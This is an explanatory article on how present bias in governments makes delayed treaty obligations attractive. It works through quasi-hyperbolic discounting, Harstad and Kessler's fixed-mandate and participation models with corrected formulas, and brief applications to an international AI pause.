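# Present-biased governments and international agreements whose obligations begin later

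## What is a present-biased government, and what is a delayed obligation?

A present-biased government gives the present extra weight over every later date. It tends to support burdensome precautions that would start later but refuse the same precautions when they would start now. A delayed obligation is a treaty duty whose burden begins some time after signature, on the due date. A present-biased government finds it easy to promise a sacrifice that starts in five years, but hard to make it when the time comes.

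The idea of present bias comes from the economics of self-control, where it helps explain why people put off saving money or doing unpleasant work. Economists later applied it to governments, and then to treaties on pollution and conservation. The treaty models describe emissions and habitats, so applying the idea to an AI pause requires a further inference. An AI pause here means an agreed halt or limit on developing AI systems beyond a stated capability or amount of computing power.

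### Discounting, and how a plan comes undone

Discounting a future payoff means counting it for less than the same payoff today. The standard method in economics is exponential discounting, which multiplies a payoff t periods ahead by δ^t, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.95, a payoff counts for 95 percent of its value one period ahead and about 90 percent two periods ahead. Each extra period of delay reduces the value by the same proportion, 5 percent, whether that period is near or distant. A government that discounts this way may care little about the future, but it does not change its mind about a plan just because the date is closer.

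Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds one number, β, to exponential discounting. A payoff today has a weight of 1, and a payoff t periods ahead has a weight of β·δ^t. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the weights on successive periods are 1, 0.665, 0.632 and 0.600. The weight falls by about a third between now and the next period, then by only 5 percent each period. A lower β means a stronger present bias, and β = 1 gives exponential discounting. Laibson named the formula in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) and used it because it imitates the hyperbola-like curves, steep at first and flatter later, that psychologists had found in the choices of animals and people.

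Suppose a measure costs 10 in the period when a government carries it out and yields 14 one period later. With the same β and δ, its value today is:

- done now: −10 + 0.7 × 0.95 × 14 = −0.69
- agreed now for the next period: 0.7 × 0.95 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0.95² × 14 = +2.19

The government refuses to act today but approves the same measure for the next period. When that period comes, the cost is in the present again, the value is back at −0.69, and the government refuses, although it has learned nothing new. This preference reversal happens because β always shrinks the benefit but shrinks the cost only when the cost lies in the future. When both lie in the future, β shrinks them equally, so δ is the only discount factor that affects the decision.

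The reversal affects only measures whose benefits fall within a certain range. For a cost of 10, this government will approve a future measure if the benefit exceeds 10.53 (10 divided by δ), but will act at once only if the benefit exceeds 15.04 (10 divided by βδ). Between these thresholds, it always wants to carry out the measure later. It does not want measures below the range at any date, and it needs no treaty to carry out those above it. A lower β widens the range by raising the upper threshold.

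Present bias differs from plain impatience, which is a low δ. A government with no present bias and a δ of 0.665 puts the same value on acting now as the government in the example, but it behaves differently when the choice concerns the next period.

| Government | Done now | Agreed now for next period |
|---|---|---|
| Present-biased (β = 0.7, δ = 0.95) | −0.69 | +2.19 |
| Patient, no bias (β = 1, δ = 0.95) | +3.30 | +3.14 |
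| Impatient, no bias (β = 1, δ = 0.665) | −0.69 | −0.46 |

The impatient government rejects the measure at both dates, so delaying the obligation does not change its decision. A negotiator who sees a state refuse a costly measure today cannot tell from the refusal alone whether its government is impatient or present-biased.

### Governments that foresee their reversals and governments that do not

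O'Donoghue and Rabin coined the term "present-biased preferences" in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). They illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Asked in February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours. On April 1, most people would put the work off and accept the extra hour. How such people act depends on whether they foresee this change. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people sophisticated if they know exactly what their future preferences will be, and naive if they believe their preferences will stay the same.

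Governments can be naive or sophisticated in the same way. Faced with the measure that costs 10 and yields 14, a naive government declines to act now but expects to act next period, and it values that plan at 2.19. One period later it makes the same plan again, and it can go on doing so indefinitely. A sophisticated government knows that the plan will fail. This knowledge does not make it act now, because acting is worth −0.69 and doing nothing is worth zero. But it would pay up to 2.19 today for a device that forced it to act next period.

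O'Donoghue and Rabin take the demand for commitment devices, from savings clubs to alcohol clinics, as evidence of sophistication, because a naive person sees no reason to restrict her own later choices. They also think that most people are between naive and sophisticated, because they underestimate how far their future behaviour will depart from their present wishes. A naive government might sign a delayed obligation as readily as a sophisticated one, but it would see little point in making the obligation hard to escape.

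### Why a state might behave this way

Economists have found several ways a government can end up choosing as if it discounted quasi-hyperbolically, even though it has no single will that could weaken when an obligation comes due.

One route is rotation in office. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, suppose that parties alternate in power and that money in the public budget is worth more to a party while it controls the spending. From this they derive

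β = (b − (1 − p)Δ) / b

The symbol b measures how much a country benefits from emitting close to the level it would choose if pollution did no harm, and so also how much it loses by emitting less. The symbol p is the probability that the party now in office will hold office at a later date, and Δ is how much more a unit of money is worth to a party in power than to a party out of power. Δ is large where parties want very different things from the budget, and Harstad and Kessler suggest that it can also stand for corruption. If p = 0.5 and Δ = 0.6b, then β = (b − 0.3b)/b = 0.7.

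The formula reflects who controls the budget at each date. A party that pays for a measure today uses a budget it controls, so it counts the whole cost. At a later date, there is a probability of 1 − p that its opponents will control the budget, and then the money matters less to it, by Δ. But pollution harms the party whether or not it governs. So the party discounts later costs but not later harm, and prefers strict measures to begin later. The bias from this source vanishes if the party is certain to stay in office (p = 1) or does not mind who spends the money (Δ = 0). It does not require a lack of willpower or disagreement between the parties about the environment. The formula simplifies by using the same p for every later date. A real cabinet is surer of being in office next month than in ten years, so its weights would probably decline more gradually than a single step from 1 to β.

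A government can also be present-biased because its voters are. *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters* (Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv, 2015) models an electorate with quasi-hyperbolic preferences over three periods. In the first period, voters put savings into assets they cannot sell early, because they foresee that they will be tempted to overspend. In the second, two candidates who care only about winning appeal to that temptation by offering transfers financed with government debt. The candidates' own time preferences play no role. Politics can make the problem worse than it is in private life, because no single voter's savings affect the debt that an election will decide, while a person who takes out a loan can see how her earlier choices shaped her later ones. The model is about public borrowing, but if voters support a treaty obligation in advance and are tempted to put it off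 when it falls due, candidates in that year have a similar reason to offer relief.

A government can also be present-biased when none of its citizens are. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) consider two citizens who discount exponentially, with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, and who choose the option with the larger sum of their utilities. If each can receive 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, the sums are 20 and 19.5, so they take the 10. If both dates are moved back by one day, the sums are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait. The impatient citizen discounts distant payoffs so heavily that the patient citizen's preferences dominate choices about the far future, while both citizens' utilities count fully today. Jackson and Yariv prove that any method of combining different discount factors must be time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and does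 not simply follow one member. Adding up the utilities of people with different discount factors, even with unequal weights, always produces present bias. In a laboratory experiment, they also asked subjects to choose on behalf of others with differing discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects showed present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent.

Pooling citizens' preferences does not necessarily make a real state present-biased. *Collective intertemporal choice*, a working paper on the same problem, separates two properties that look identical in an individual. Time consistency means that a plan that is best at one date remains best at later dates. Time invariance means that preferences stay the same when all dates shift by the same amount. The two citizens reverse themselves only because they reset the weights each day, giving the new "today" full weight for both of them.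 If they kept the first day's weights, they would stick to their plan. Whether pooling makes a real state present-biased therefore depends on whether each government resets the weights, which seems likely when new ministers and legislators consult what citizens want at the time. Real legislatures also vote instead of adding up utilities, and Jackson and Yariv find that voting leads to cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, rather than to preferences that a single β can describe.

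The oldest explanation of present bias starts from concern for descendants. E. S. Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the β-δ formula in 1968 to describe a line of generations, each of which cares about all its successors but somewhat less than about itself. A parent's concern falls sharply between herself and her children, and much less between her children and her grandchildren. Once grown, the children have the same sharp drop in concern between themselves and their own children. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) derives a related result for governments, in which a planner who adds up the welfare of several generations has a discount rate that changes over time, and so makes plans that later planners will want to revise.

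These routes make present bias in governments plausible, but they do not establish how large it is. Iverson and Karp (2017), in *Carbon taxes and climate commitment with non-constant time preference*, collect estimates of β that include 0.8 from credit card use, about 0.5 from consumption over the life cycle and 0.34 from decisions about work and welfare. These estimates all concern individuals, and the evidence for individuals is itself mixed, since Jackson and Yariv cite experiments in which many people facing very simple choices were time-consistent. A β of 0.7 for a government is an illustrative value within this range.

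Iverson and Karp also expect the shape of the β-δ formula to cause a large error when it is applied to climate policy over centuries. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a government disagrees with its successor next period exactly as much as with its successor in a hundred years. If discount rates decline gradually, it disagrees more with more distant successors. The combined weight that Jackson and Yariv's two citizens put on a payoff declines in this way, falling by 35 percent over the first day, about 32 percent over the second and about 28 percent over the third. The β-δ formula is therefore a better guide to obligations a few periods away than to those centuries away.

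### What states do without a treaty

Harstad and Kessler's model separates the damage a state does to itself from the damage it does to others. Own harm, γ, is the damage that one unit of a state's activity causes at home. Spillover, ε, is the damage that the same unit causes in each other state. If g is a country's emissions and G its stock of pollution, then

G next period = q·G now + γ·(its own g) + ε·(the sum of all other countries' g)

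where q is the share of the old stock that remains. The spillover ratio, ε/γ, is 1 for climate change, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. It is lower for regional problems, and lower still for something like a wetland whose loss mostly hurts the country that drains it.

Business as usual is what each state does when it acts alone and without commitment. In the model, each government takes the policies of the others as given and does not reward or punish them for their past conduct. It then cuts its emissions by

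γδC/b

where C is the discounted total of the harm from one unit of pollution as the pollution slowly fades. The spillover ε is missing from the expression because a state acting alone ignores the harm it does abroad. The absence of β is more surprising. It follows from the way Harstad and Kessler set up rotation: the party in office weighs the full cost of today's cuts against the full harm they prevent. Present bias enters through what that party wants from later governments, which is cuts of γδC/(βb). With β = 0.7 this is 43 percent more than those governments will actually deliver, and it would be so even if the country had no neighbours.

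For all n states together, the best level of cuts from the first generation's standpoint is δ(γ + (n − 1)ε)C/(βb). With ten states, that is 2.7 times business as usual if the spillover ratio is 0.1 and 14.3 times if it is 1. The domestic factor, 1/β, is 1.43 in both cases, but in the second, neglect of other states accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. The proportion matters because a government may want a treaty to change what other countries do or to bind its own successors, and Harstad and Kessler find that present bias enlarges membership most where spillovers are small.

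### The stages of a treaty

States take on treaty duties in stages. They negotiate a text and adopt it, which at a large conference usually takes a two-thirds vote. Representatives then sign it. For most important treaties, the signature does not yet bind the state. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999), it expresses a willingness to continue the process. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, and the interval between signature and ratification gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. The treaty enters into force once the conditions it sets are met, often a fixed number of ratifications and sometimes a further waiting period.

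A state has more legal duties once a treaty is in force for it than when it has only signed. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state that has signed subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. Once the treaty is in force for a state, the state must perform it in good faith and may not use its domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. It may withdraw only as the treaty or the Convention allows.

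A treaty can enter into force before its obligations fall due. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, commits states to phase down HFCs, which are gases that warm the climate. According to *Kigali Story*, a web page by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the parties adopted the Amendment on 15 October 2016, it reached the required 20 ratifications on 17 November 2017, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019. Controls began in 2019 for developed countries and in 2024 for a first group of developing countries. For a second group, according to a later UNEP briefing, they are to begin in 2028, more than eleven years after the Amendment was adopted. A government in that second group could ratify early and be bound for years before the controls applied to it.

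A present-biased government cares about when the cost of an obligation arrives, which can differ from the date in the agreement. A limit that applies from 2035 is only partly a delayed obligation if industry has to start rebuilding its plants in 2027 to meet it. In Harstad and Kessler's model, which has no such lead time, a government signs in one period and the cuts begin in the next, so it bears no cost in the period when it signs.

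## Why would a government accept later what it refuses today?

A present-biased government can accept later what it refuses today because β shrinks the cost of a measure only when that cost lies in the future. Let C be the cost of a measure in the period when the government carries it out, and B the benefit one period later. If the measure is due now, its value today is

−C + βδB

If it is due k periods ahead, for k of at least 1, its value today is

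β·δ^k·(δB − C)

The sign of the second expression depends only on whether δB exceeds C, because present bias can shrink a future gain but not turn it into a loss. The sign therefore changes at most once, between k = 0 and k = 1, and every further period of delay multiplies the value by δ. The measure that costs 10 and yields 14 is worth −0.69 now, 2.19 if due next period, 1.79 if due in five periods and 1.38 if due in ten. The government prefers the nearest future date, so quasi-hyperbolic discounting explains a short delay, but a distant due date needs another explanation.

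Governments that would have acted at once may also wait if they are allowed to. Suppose the benefit is 20 instead of 14. Acting now is worth 3.30, so a government that can only choose between now and never will act now. Starting in the next period is worth 5.99, so a government that can choose either date will choose the later one. A treaty that lets every state start later may therefore persuade reluctant governments to join, but it may also delay action by governments that were willing to start now.

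### What people do when they can commit to later

Experiments on individuals show that delay can make people more willing to accept a commitment. In *Future lock-in*, Rogers and Bazerman (2008) ran four experiments on options that people feel they should choose but do not want to, in donations, public policy and self-improvement. People chose these options more often when they would take effect in the distant future rather than soon. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Help People Do the Right Thing* describes a similar finding by Anna Breman of the University of Arizona. Regular donors to a charity raised their donations more when asked for a future increase than for an immediate one.

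Discounting may be only part of the reason. Rogers and Bazerman found that people think more abstractly about what they should do than about what they want to do, and that this difference partly explains the effect. If distance makes a choice more abstract, a distant due date could appeal to a government for a reason that the β-δ formula leaves out.

Offering people the option to delay saving can reduce how much they save. *Save More Today or Tomorrow* (Reiff, Dai and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment that compared two mailings about retirement saving, sent to a total of 5,196 employees of four American universities. One mailing offered only an immediate increase in contributions, while the other offered a choice of an increase immediately or in two to six months. Adding the later option reduced immediate enrolment from 7.5 to 5.9 percent. Total enrolment did not rise (12.3 percent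 without the later option and 11.6 percent with it), and average savings over the period fell.

According to Reiff and colleagues, the fall occurred because people who see "now" and "later" side by side infer that the matter is not urgent. In a later online experiment, they offered people a financial assessment. Sign-up was 32 percent when people could only take it immediately, 48 percent when they could choose between now and later, and 57 percent when they heard of the later date only after declining the immediate one. A treaty negotiator could use the same order, proposing an immediate start and conceding a later one only to states that refuse. But governments have their own advisers to judge urgency, and may read less into the order of the offers than employees do.

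### Reasons for a longer delay

The β-δ formula does not fix the length of a period. If present bias comes from rotation in office, the present could last as long as a term. With a four-year period and the same annual discounting, δ is about 0.81, and the measure that costs 10 and yields 14 a period later is worth −2.02 to the government today if it starts this term and +0.80 if it starts next term. The government would then want a due date after the next election, whether that election is four months or four years away.

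A party's hold on office may also weaken gradually. In Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, a unit of public money costs a party 1 + Δ while it governs and 1 + pΔ on average at a later date, where p is its chance of governing then. This makes β equal to (1 + pΔ)/(1 + Δ), or 0.7 if p = 0.5 and Δ = 1.5. Harstad notes that preferences no longer take the simple β-δ form when incumbents have an advantage. Suppose that the party's chance of governing does not drop to one half at once but falls by a tenth each period, from certainty now to one half in the fifth period, and then stays there. The values of the same measure become:

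| Measure due in | Chance of governing drops at once to 0.5 | Chance falls gradually to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| this period | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1 period | 2.19 | −0.09 |
| 2 periods | 2.08 | 0.46 |
| 3 periods | 1.98 | 0.95 |
| 5 periods | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 10 periods | 1.38 | 1.38 |

The party whose chance falls gradually still refuses a start in the next period and most prefers a start in the fifth. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how electoral politics could delay a measure's start by several years without any change in the measure itself.

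A longer wait can also make the measure better. In the example, starting in five periods is worth more than starting in one if preparation lowers the cost from 10 to below about 9.25 or raises the benefit from 14 to above about 14.8. Harstad describes one way this could happen. If an organised industry expects the government to set stricter rules when the industry's costs fall, it has no reason to invest in lowering those costs. But if the government can commit to a fixed standard in advance, the industry gains from investing before the standard applies. This suggests that states preparing an AI pause could use the interval to build ways of verifying one another's compliance, which would make the pause worth more to each of them.

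Preparation also has a cost, though, and much of it comes early. If five periods of preparation cut the cost of the measure to 8, the value today rises to 2.87, which is 0.68 more than for an unprepared start in the next period. A government that had to spend more than 0.68 today to prepare would prefer the unprepared start. If it naively expected to prepare later, it could reach the due date unprepared.

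Harm accumulates while a government waits. In Harstad and Kessler's model, if nine tenths of the pollution stock survives each period, five periods of unchanged emissions leave 4.1 periods' worth in place when the limit begins. The value-of-delay formula omits this harm because it assigns the measure the same benefit whenever it starts. If waiting instead reduces the benefit by 6 percent a period, a measure that yields 14 today will yield 10.27 in five periods. Its discounted benefit is then less than its cost, so the government rejects it. This government would refuse to start now, agree to start in one to four periods, and refuse any later date. The loss from delaying an AI pause could be large, since developers keep the knowledge and systems they acquire before the limit applies. This is inferred from the pollution model, although pollution fades over time and developers retain what they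 acquire.

### A treaty with the same duty for every member

Harstad and Kessler use the appeal of delay to explain why states join fixed-mandate treaties, which set the same duty for each member regardless of how many join. In their model, a neutral arbitrator proposes that each member raise its emission cuts by a fraction α above business as usual. States can sign in any period, and the duty starts in the next period and lasts forever.

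If β = 1, no state signs, however small α is. Under business as usual, a state already cuts emissions until any further cut would cost more than the harm it would prevent at home. The other members would give the state nothing in return for signing, because their duties do not depend on whether it signs.

If β is below 1, the government in office discounts the cost of later cuts but not the harm they prevent. The cost of each extra unit rises as cuts deepen. Measured against the harm it prevents at home, the average unit of extra restraint costs 1 + α/2, which today's government counts as β(1 + α/2). Signing pays as long as this is no more than 1, which gives a largest acceptable mandate of

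α* = 2(1 − β)/β

The mandate that the government would most like its successors to follow is half as large, (1 − β)/β.

| β | Extra restraint the government likes best | Most it will accept (α*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 200% |

At α*, a government neither gains nor loses from binding its own successors, but it benefits from the other members' restraint. An arbitrator who cares about harm across borders would therefore raise the mandate to α* unless a lower one already reached the efficient level. If states differ in β, the ones with the strongest present bias join. At a mandate of 50 percent, only governments with a β of 0.8 or less would join.

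A government's decision does not depend on how many others sign, assuming each unit of pollution does the same damage however much there already is. In the abstract of a 2025 version, Harstad and Kessler apply this to the Paris Agreement and argue that the coalition would not unravel if the United States left. Harstad's chapter shows that if damage rises more steeply as pollution builds up, a country wants to emit more when others emit less, so its preferred restraint depends on theirs. By inference, if a government regards advanced AI as a source of power over its rivals, its willingness to restrain itself would probably also depend on what they do.

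### Can a fixed mandate reach the efficient level?

Harstad and Kessler also give a condition for a fixed mandate to achieve the level of cuts that is best for all n states together. In the September 2024 working paper, the condition is

β ≤ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)ε/(2γ))

It does not follow from the paper's other equations. The efficient level there is δ(γ + (n − 1)ε)C/(βb), where C is now the discounted harm from a unit of pollution. The most that states will accept is (1 + α*) times business as usual, which comes to (2 − β)γδC/(βb). Setting the second at least as high as the first, and cancelling the common terms, gives

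β ≤ 1 − (n − 1)ε/γ

The corrected condition is much harder to satisfy. With ten states and a spillover ratio of 0.1, the printed condition holds for any β up to 0.69, while the corrected one requires a β of 0.1 or less. With a spillover ratio of 1, the printed condition could hold at a β of 0.18, but the corrected one cannot hold at all, even with two states.

The printed condition would be right if the efficient level had no β in its denominator. That level would be best for a planner who counts the cost of cuts in full at every date, as the government in office at that date does. The paper defines efficiency from the standpoint of the first generation, which discounts later costs and so wants deeper cuts. The discrepancy does not affect the formula for α* or the result that states will join a fixed-mandate treaty. But it means that such a treaty falls short of the efficient level in many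 cases where, according to the working paper, it reaches that level. Harstad and Kessler published the article in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2025, and this correction applies to the 2024 text.

### Why the duty starts in the next period

Harstad and Kessler argue that fewer states would join if the duty began on signature instead of one period later. For a permanent treaty with a fixed mandate, their payoffs imply that with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, starting the duty at once lowers the largest mandate a government will accept only from 86 to 80 percent, because the burden of one period is small relative to an endless series of later gains. For a treaty that lasts only two periods, the largest acceptable mandate falls from 86 to 34 percent. The start date therefore matters more for temporary agreements, including some forms of AI pause.

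An immediate start also gives governments a reason to put off signing, even when the treaty is permanent. If the duty begins upon signature, today's government would rather have its successor sign next period, because the same later governments would be bound and today's would be exempt. The successor will have the same reason to wait. If the duty begins one period after signature, today's government is exempt either way. Waiting would only exempt its successor too, so today's government prefers to sign now. The delay removes the temptation to put off signing, but not the temptation to break the promise later.

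### When a government can bind its successors at home

A fixed-mandate treaty appeals to a government only if the government cannot commit to future policy at home. A government with β = 0.7 that could fix future policy by itself would choose 43 percent more restraint than business as usual. A treaty with the same mandate would add nothing, and a stricter one would make the government worse off. Harstad and Kessler conclude that no state would then join a fixed-mandate treaty. On their account, large memberships in such treaties suggest that governments find it hard to bind their successors domestically.

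Domestic rules can also restrain a present-biased government, but the best rule depends on how strong the bias is. Bergmann and Moretti (2026), in *Trading budget deficits for public investment*, compare rules that limit borrowing by such governments. When the bias is moderate, a ban on deficits leaves society worse off than no rule, and a limit set at the level a social planner would choose does better than either. When the bias is severe, the ban does best.

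The government also has to stop its successor from rewriting the rule. Harstad and Kessler point out that a successor who breaks a domestic commitment can announce a new one and skip the penalty for breaking the old one, because it needs nobody else's consent. If every successor can do this, none is penalized for breaking the commitment. A treaty has an advantage over a domestic promise with the same content because the other parties may refuse to start again on the same terms.

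A government can also influence its successors without any formal rule. Harstad describes how it can invest in technology that makes later cuts cheaper, so that the next government chooses to cut more. If damage rises steeply with the stock of pollution, a government can also, perversely, emit more today so that its successor has a stronger reason to emit less.

### What the power to commit is worth

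Iverson and Karp estimate how much a government would gain from locking in future climate policy. In their model, each decade has its own planner, who cares about the distant future more than a constant discount rate would allow. The planner's discounting mixes annual rates of 3 percent and 0.1 percent, with a weight of one fifth on the lower rate. Without commitment, emissions stay at about a third of their current level. If the first planner can set policy forever, emissions eventually fall to a third of that level.

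In their 2017 working paper, Iverson and Karp find that permanent commitment is worth 2.3 percent of gross world product to the first generation, or about 16 trillion dollars, while climate policy without commitment is worth 13.3 percent. A commitment of a few decades is worth almost nothing, and a commitment must last 160 years to be worth 1 percent of gross world product. They infer that searching for a commitment device is probably futile, since short commitments have little value and long ones would be very hard to sustain. In the version published in 2021, they find that a 100-year commitment adds less than 2 percent to the value of climate policy without commitment.

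These results depend on discount rates that decline gradually, so that a short commitment settles only minor disagreements with nearby successors. That is why they seem to leave little reason to sign a treaty to bind one's successors. In Harstad and Kessler's model, by contrast, each period of commitment is worth the same, apart from discounting by δ, so with δ = 0.95 the first ten periods provide 40 percent of the value of a permanent commitment.

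The two models also differ in why decision-makers disagree. In Iverson and Karp's, planners disagree because they are at different distances in time from future generations, and elections play no part. In the other, a party that may lose office in two years disagrees with its possible successor about the third year's budget, so it would value a commitment covering that year. Rotation in office is therefore the more plausible reason to want a treaty as a commitment device when the obligations are due within a decade or two.

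Climate damage arrives late and lasts, so a government that cuts emissions today passes on a lasting benefit to the future, which may give it some power over what happens then. *Consistent climate policies* treats this delay and persistence as a commitment device. In its quantitative model, the effect makes the emission tax 20 times as high as in a benchmark where climate protection has to earn the same return as other investments. Such a government has a reason to act now, without waiting for a treaty to bind its successors.

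## Does present bias bring more states into a treaty?

Present bias can bring more states into a treaty, but only if their restraint mainly protects the states that exercise it. In a fixed-mandate treaty, a state can decide whether to join without regard to how many others do. In a deep treaty, the duties reflect all the harm members do to one another, so they rise with each new member. A state must then weigh the restraint it would gain from the others against the restraint it would have to exercise in return. Economists study this choice with a participation game, which predicts very small treaties when governments have no present bias.

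### The standard participation game

The game has two stages. First, each state decides whether to join. Then the members jointly choose the duties that maximize the sum of their payoffs, while each outsider free-rides, acting only in its own interest and benefiting from the members' restraint. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). Each state assumes that its choice will not lead others to join or leave, but that the members will adjust their duties to the new membership.

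Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, works through a simple case in which the harm is fully shared. The model is linear-quadratic: each unit of pollution does the same damage, and the cost of departing from the level a state would choose for itself rises with the square of the departure. Choose units so that each member adds one unit of restraint for every fellow member, and one unit is worth 1 to each other state. In a treaty with m members, each then adds m − 1 units to business as usual, at a net cost to itself of (m − 1)²/2. If a member left, it would save this cost. But each of the m − 1 remaining members would have one state fewer to consider and would restrain itself by one unit less, so the leaver would lose m − 1. Staying pays if

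(m − 1)²/2 ≤ m − 1, which means m ≤ 3

In a treaty with two members, each gives up 0.5 to keep restraint worth 1. With three members, each gives up 2 to keep 2, so it is indifferent between staying and leaving. With four, each would give up 4.5 to keep 3, and with ten, 40.5 to keep 9. The sacrifice rises with the square of the number of fellow members, while the loss from leaving rises only in proportion to that number. More harmful pollution would not change the result, because doubling the damage from each unit would make both the sacrifice and the loss from leaving four times as large.

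Such a small treaty achieves little. In a world of ten states, three members together add 6 units of restraint, while all ten would add 90.

Real treaties have many more members than the predicted three. As Harstad notes, 37 countries committed to emission cuts under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, and nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement of 2015. Economists call this mismatch the paradox of international agreements. Harstad and Kessler caution that counting signatories can exaggerate it. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, Canada ratified and later withdrew, Eastern European members had very lax commitments, and developing countries ratified without any binding limit. Even a strict count of the protocol's members, however, gives far more than three. The prediction also depends on the linear-quadratic model, and Harstad cites work by Karp and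 Simon showing that other cost and damage functions can support large coalitions.

### How present bias changes the calculation

Harstad and Kessler add quasi-hyperbolic discounting to this game. In their version, members are certain to comply, and their duties begin one period after they sign and last forever. A government that joins therefore benefits from binding its own successors as well as from the restraint of other states.

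The derivation is easiest to follow if one unit of restraint is the amount that today's government would like its successors to exercise for their own country's sake, which is γδC/(βb). Without a treaty, they will exercise only γδC/b, or β units. Let s stand for the spillover ratio, ε/γ. Four quantities then decide whether a state wants to be the m-th member:

1. The treaty asks each member for 1 + (m − 1)s units: one for its own country and s for each fellow member.
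2. Outside the treaty, the state's future governments fall short of what today's government wants by 1 − β units. This costs today's government (1 − β)²/2, and joining removes the shortfall.
3. Inside the treaty, the duty exceeds what today's government wants by (m − 1)s units. This costs it (m − 1)²s²/2.
4. If the state stayed out, each of the m − 1 other members would restrain itself by s units less. Each of these units is worth s to the state, so it would lose (m − 1)s².

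Joining pays if the cost in step 3 is no larger than the two gains together:

(m − 1)²s²/2 ≤ (m − 1)s² + (1 − β)²/2

Collecting the terms in m gives

(m − 1)(m − 3) ≤ ((1 − β)/s)²

and so the largest coalition is the largest whole number that satisfies

m ≤ 2 + √(1 + ((1 − β)/s)²)

If β = 1, the square root is 1 and the limit is three, as in the standard game. If β is below 1, the gain from binding one's successors can outweigh some of the cost of a deeper treaty. With β = 0.7 and a spillover ratio of 0.1, the calculation for treaties of different sizes is:

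| Members | Cost of restraint for others' sake | Gain from others' restraint | Gain from binding successors | Net gain from membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.045 | +0.045 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.045 | +0.005 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.045 | −0.030 |
| 9 | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0.045 | −0.195 |

A fifth state would gain by joining, but a sixth would lose. A treaty of four would not be externally stable, because an outsider would want to become the fifth member. The model therefore predicts a treaty of exactly five.

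A government gains the same amount from binding its successors whatever the treaty's size, but the net burden of considering other members grows as the treaty does. Present bias can therefore make membership worthwhile in a larger treaty, but only up to a limit. When the spillover ratio s is small compared with 1 − β, that limit is about 2 + (1 − β)/s members, so halving s roughly doubles the number of members beyond the first two.

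If a government could fix future policy by itself, a treaty would offer no added gain from binding its successors, just as fixed-mandate treaties offer none. Harstad and Kessler find that the limit would then return to three.

### A correction to the formula

Harstad and Kessler's working paper of September 2024 prints a different formula:

m ≤ 2 + √(1 + (1 − β²)/s²)

The printed formula contains 1 − β² where the derivation gives (1 − β)². Near the end of the paper's proof, one line has β²γ² − 2βγ² under the square root, and the next line mistakenly replaces this with −β²γ². The two expressions are equal when β is 0 or 1, so the mistake does not show in the standard case without present bias. For every value in between, the printed formula gives too large a coalition, unless rounding down removes the difference. Harstad's chapter on the politics of global public goods repeats the printed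 formula.

The error can be large. At β = 0.7 and a spillover ratio of 0.1, the printed formula allows nine members, although the ninth would lose 0.195 by belonging. The following table gives the largest coalition for several strengths of present bias:

| β | Spillover ratio 0.01 | Spillover ratio 0.05 | Spillover ratio 0.1 | Spillover ratio 0.1, as printed | Spillover ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
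| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 32 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 52 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 3 |

The correction also affects when every state would join. With ten states and a spillover ratio of 0.1, the printed condition for all ten to join is that β is at most 0.61. The correct condition is that β is at most 0.21, which is a far stronger bias than most estimates for individuals.

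These corrections apply to the two 2024 texts. Harstad and Kessler state in the abstract of their 2025 version that present bias raises the number of signatories, especially when international spillovers are limited. In a presentation of the published article, Harstad (2025) adds that treaties can exploit domestic political problems especially well if states negotiate future decisions instead of present ones. Both statements still hold after the corrections, but present bias has to be stronger, or spillovers smaller, to produce a treaty of a given size.

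### Why fully shared harm keeps the limit at three

When harm is fully shared (a spillover ratio of 1), present bias never brings in a fourth member. That member would lose 4.5 by restraining itself for the sake of others and gain 3 from the restraint it secures from them, so it needs another 1.5 to break even. The gain from binding its successors is (1 − β)²/2, which cannot exceed 0.5 even if β falls to zero. The mistaken formula, (1 − β²)/2, leads to the same conclusion because it cannot exceed 0.5 either.

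For a fourth member to join, the spillover ratio must be at most 0.58 × (1 − β). With β = 0.7, that limit is about 0.17, so the state must do at least six times as much damage to itself as to any one of the others. For a treaty of 100 states, the limit is about 0.003. Harstad and Kessler's argument for large treaties therefore works best for problems such as the loss of local habitats. It cannot explain wide participation in a deep treaty on climate change, where the harm is fully shared.

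Even with fully shared harm, present bias makes the three members promise more, because the negotiating governments want more restraint from their successors. Each member would promise 3 times its business-as-usual restraint without present bias and 4.3 times with β = 0.7. Present bias therefore deepens the treaty without adding members, provided that members keep their promises when the obligations begin.

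When the spillover ratio is low, present bias brings more states into the treaty and leads each to promise more. At a ratio of 0.1, three unbiased governments would join and each promise 1.2 times business-as-usual restraint, while five governments with β = 0.7 would join and each promise twice business-as-usual restraint. But each biased government wanted about two fifths of its extra restraint for its own country anyway.

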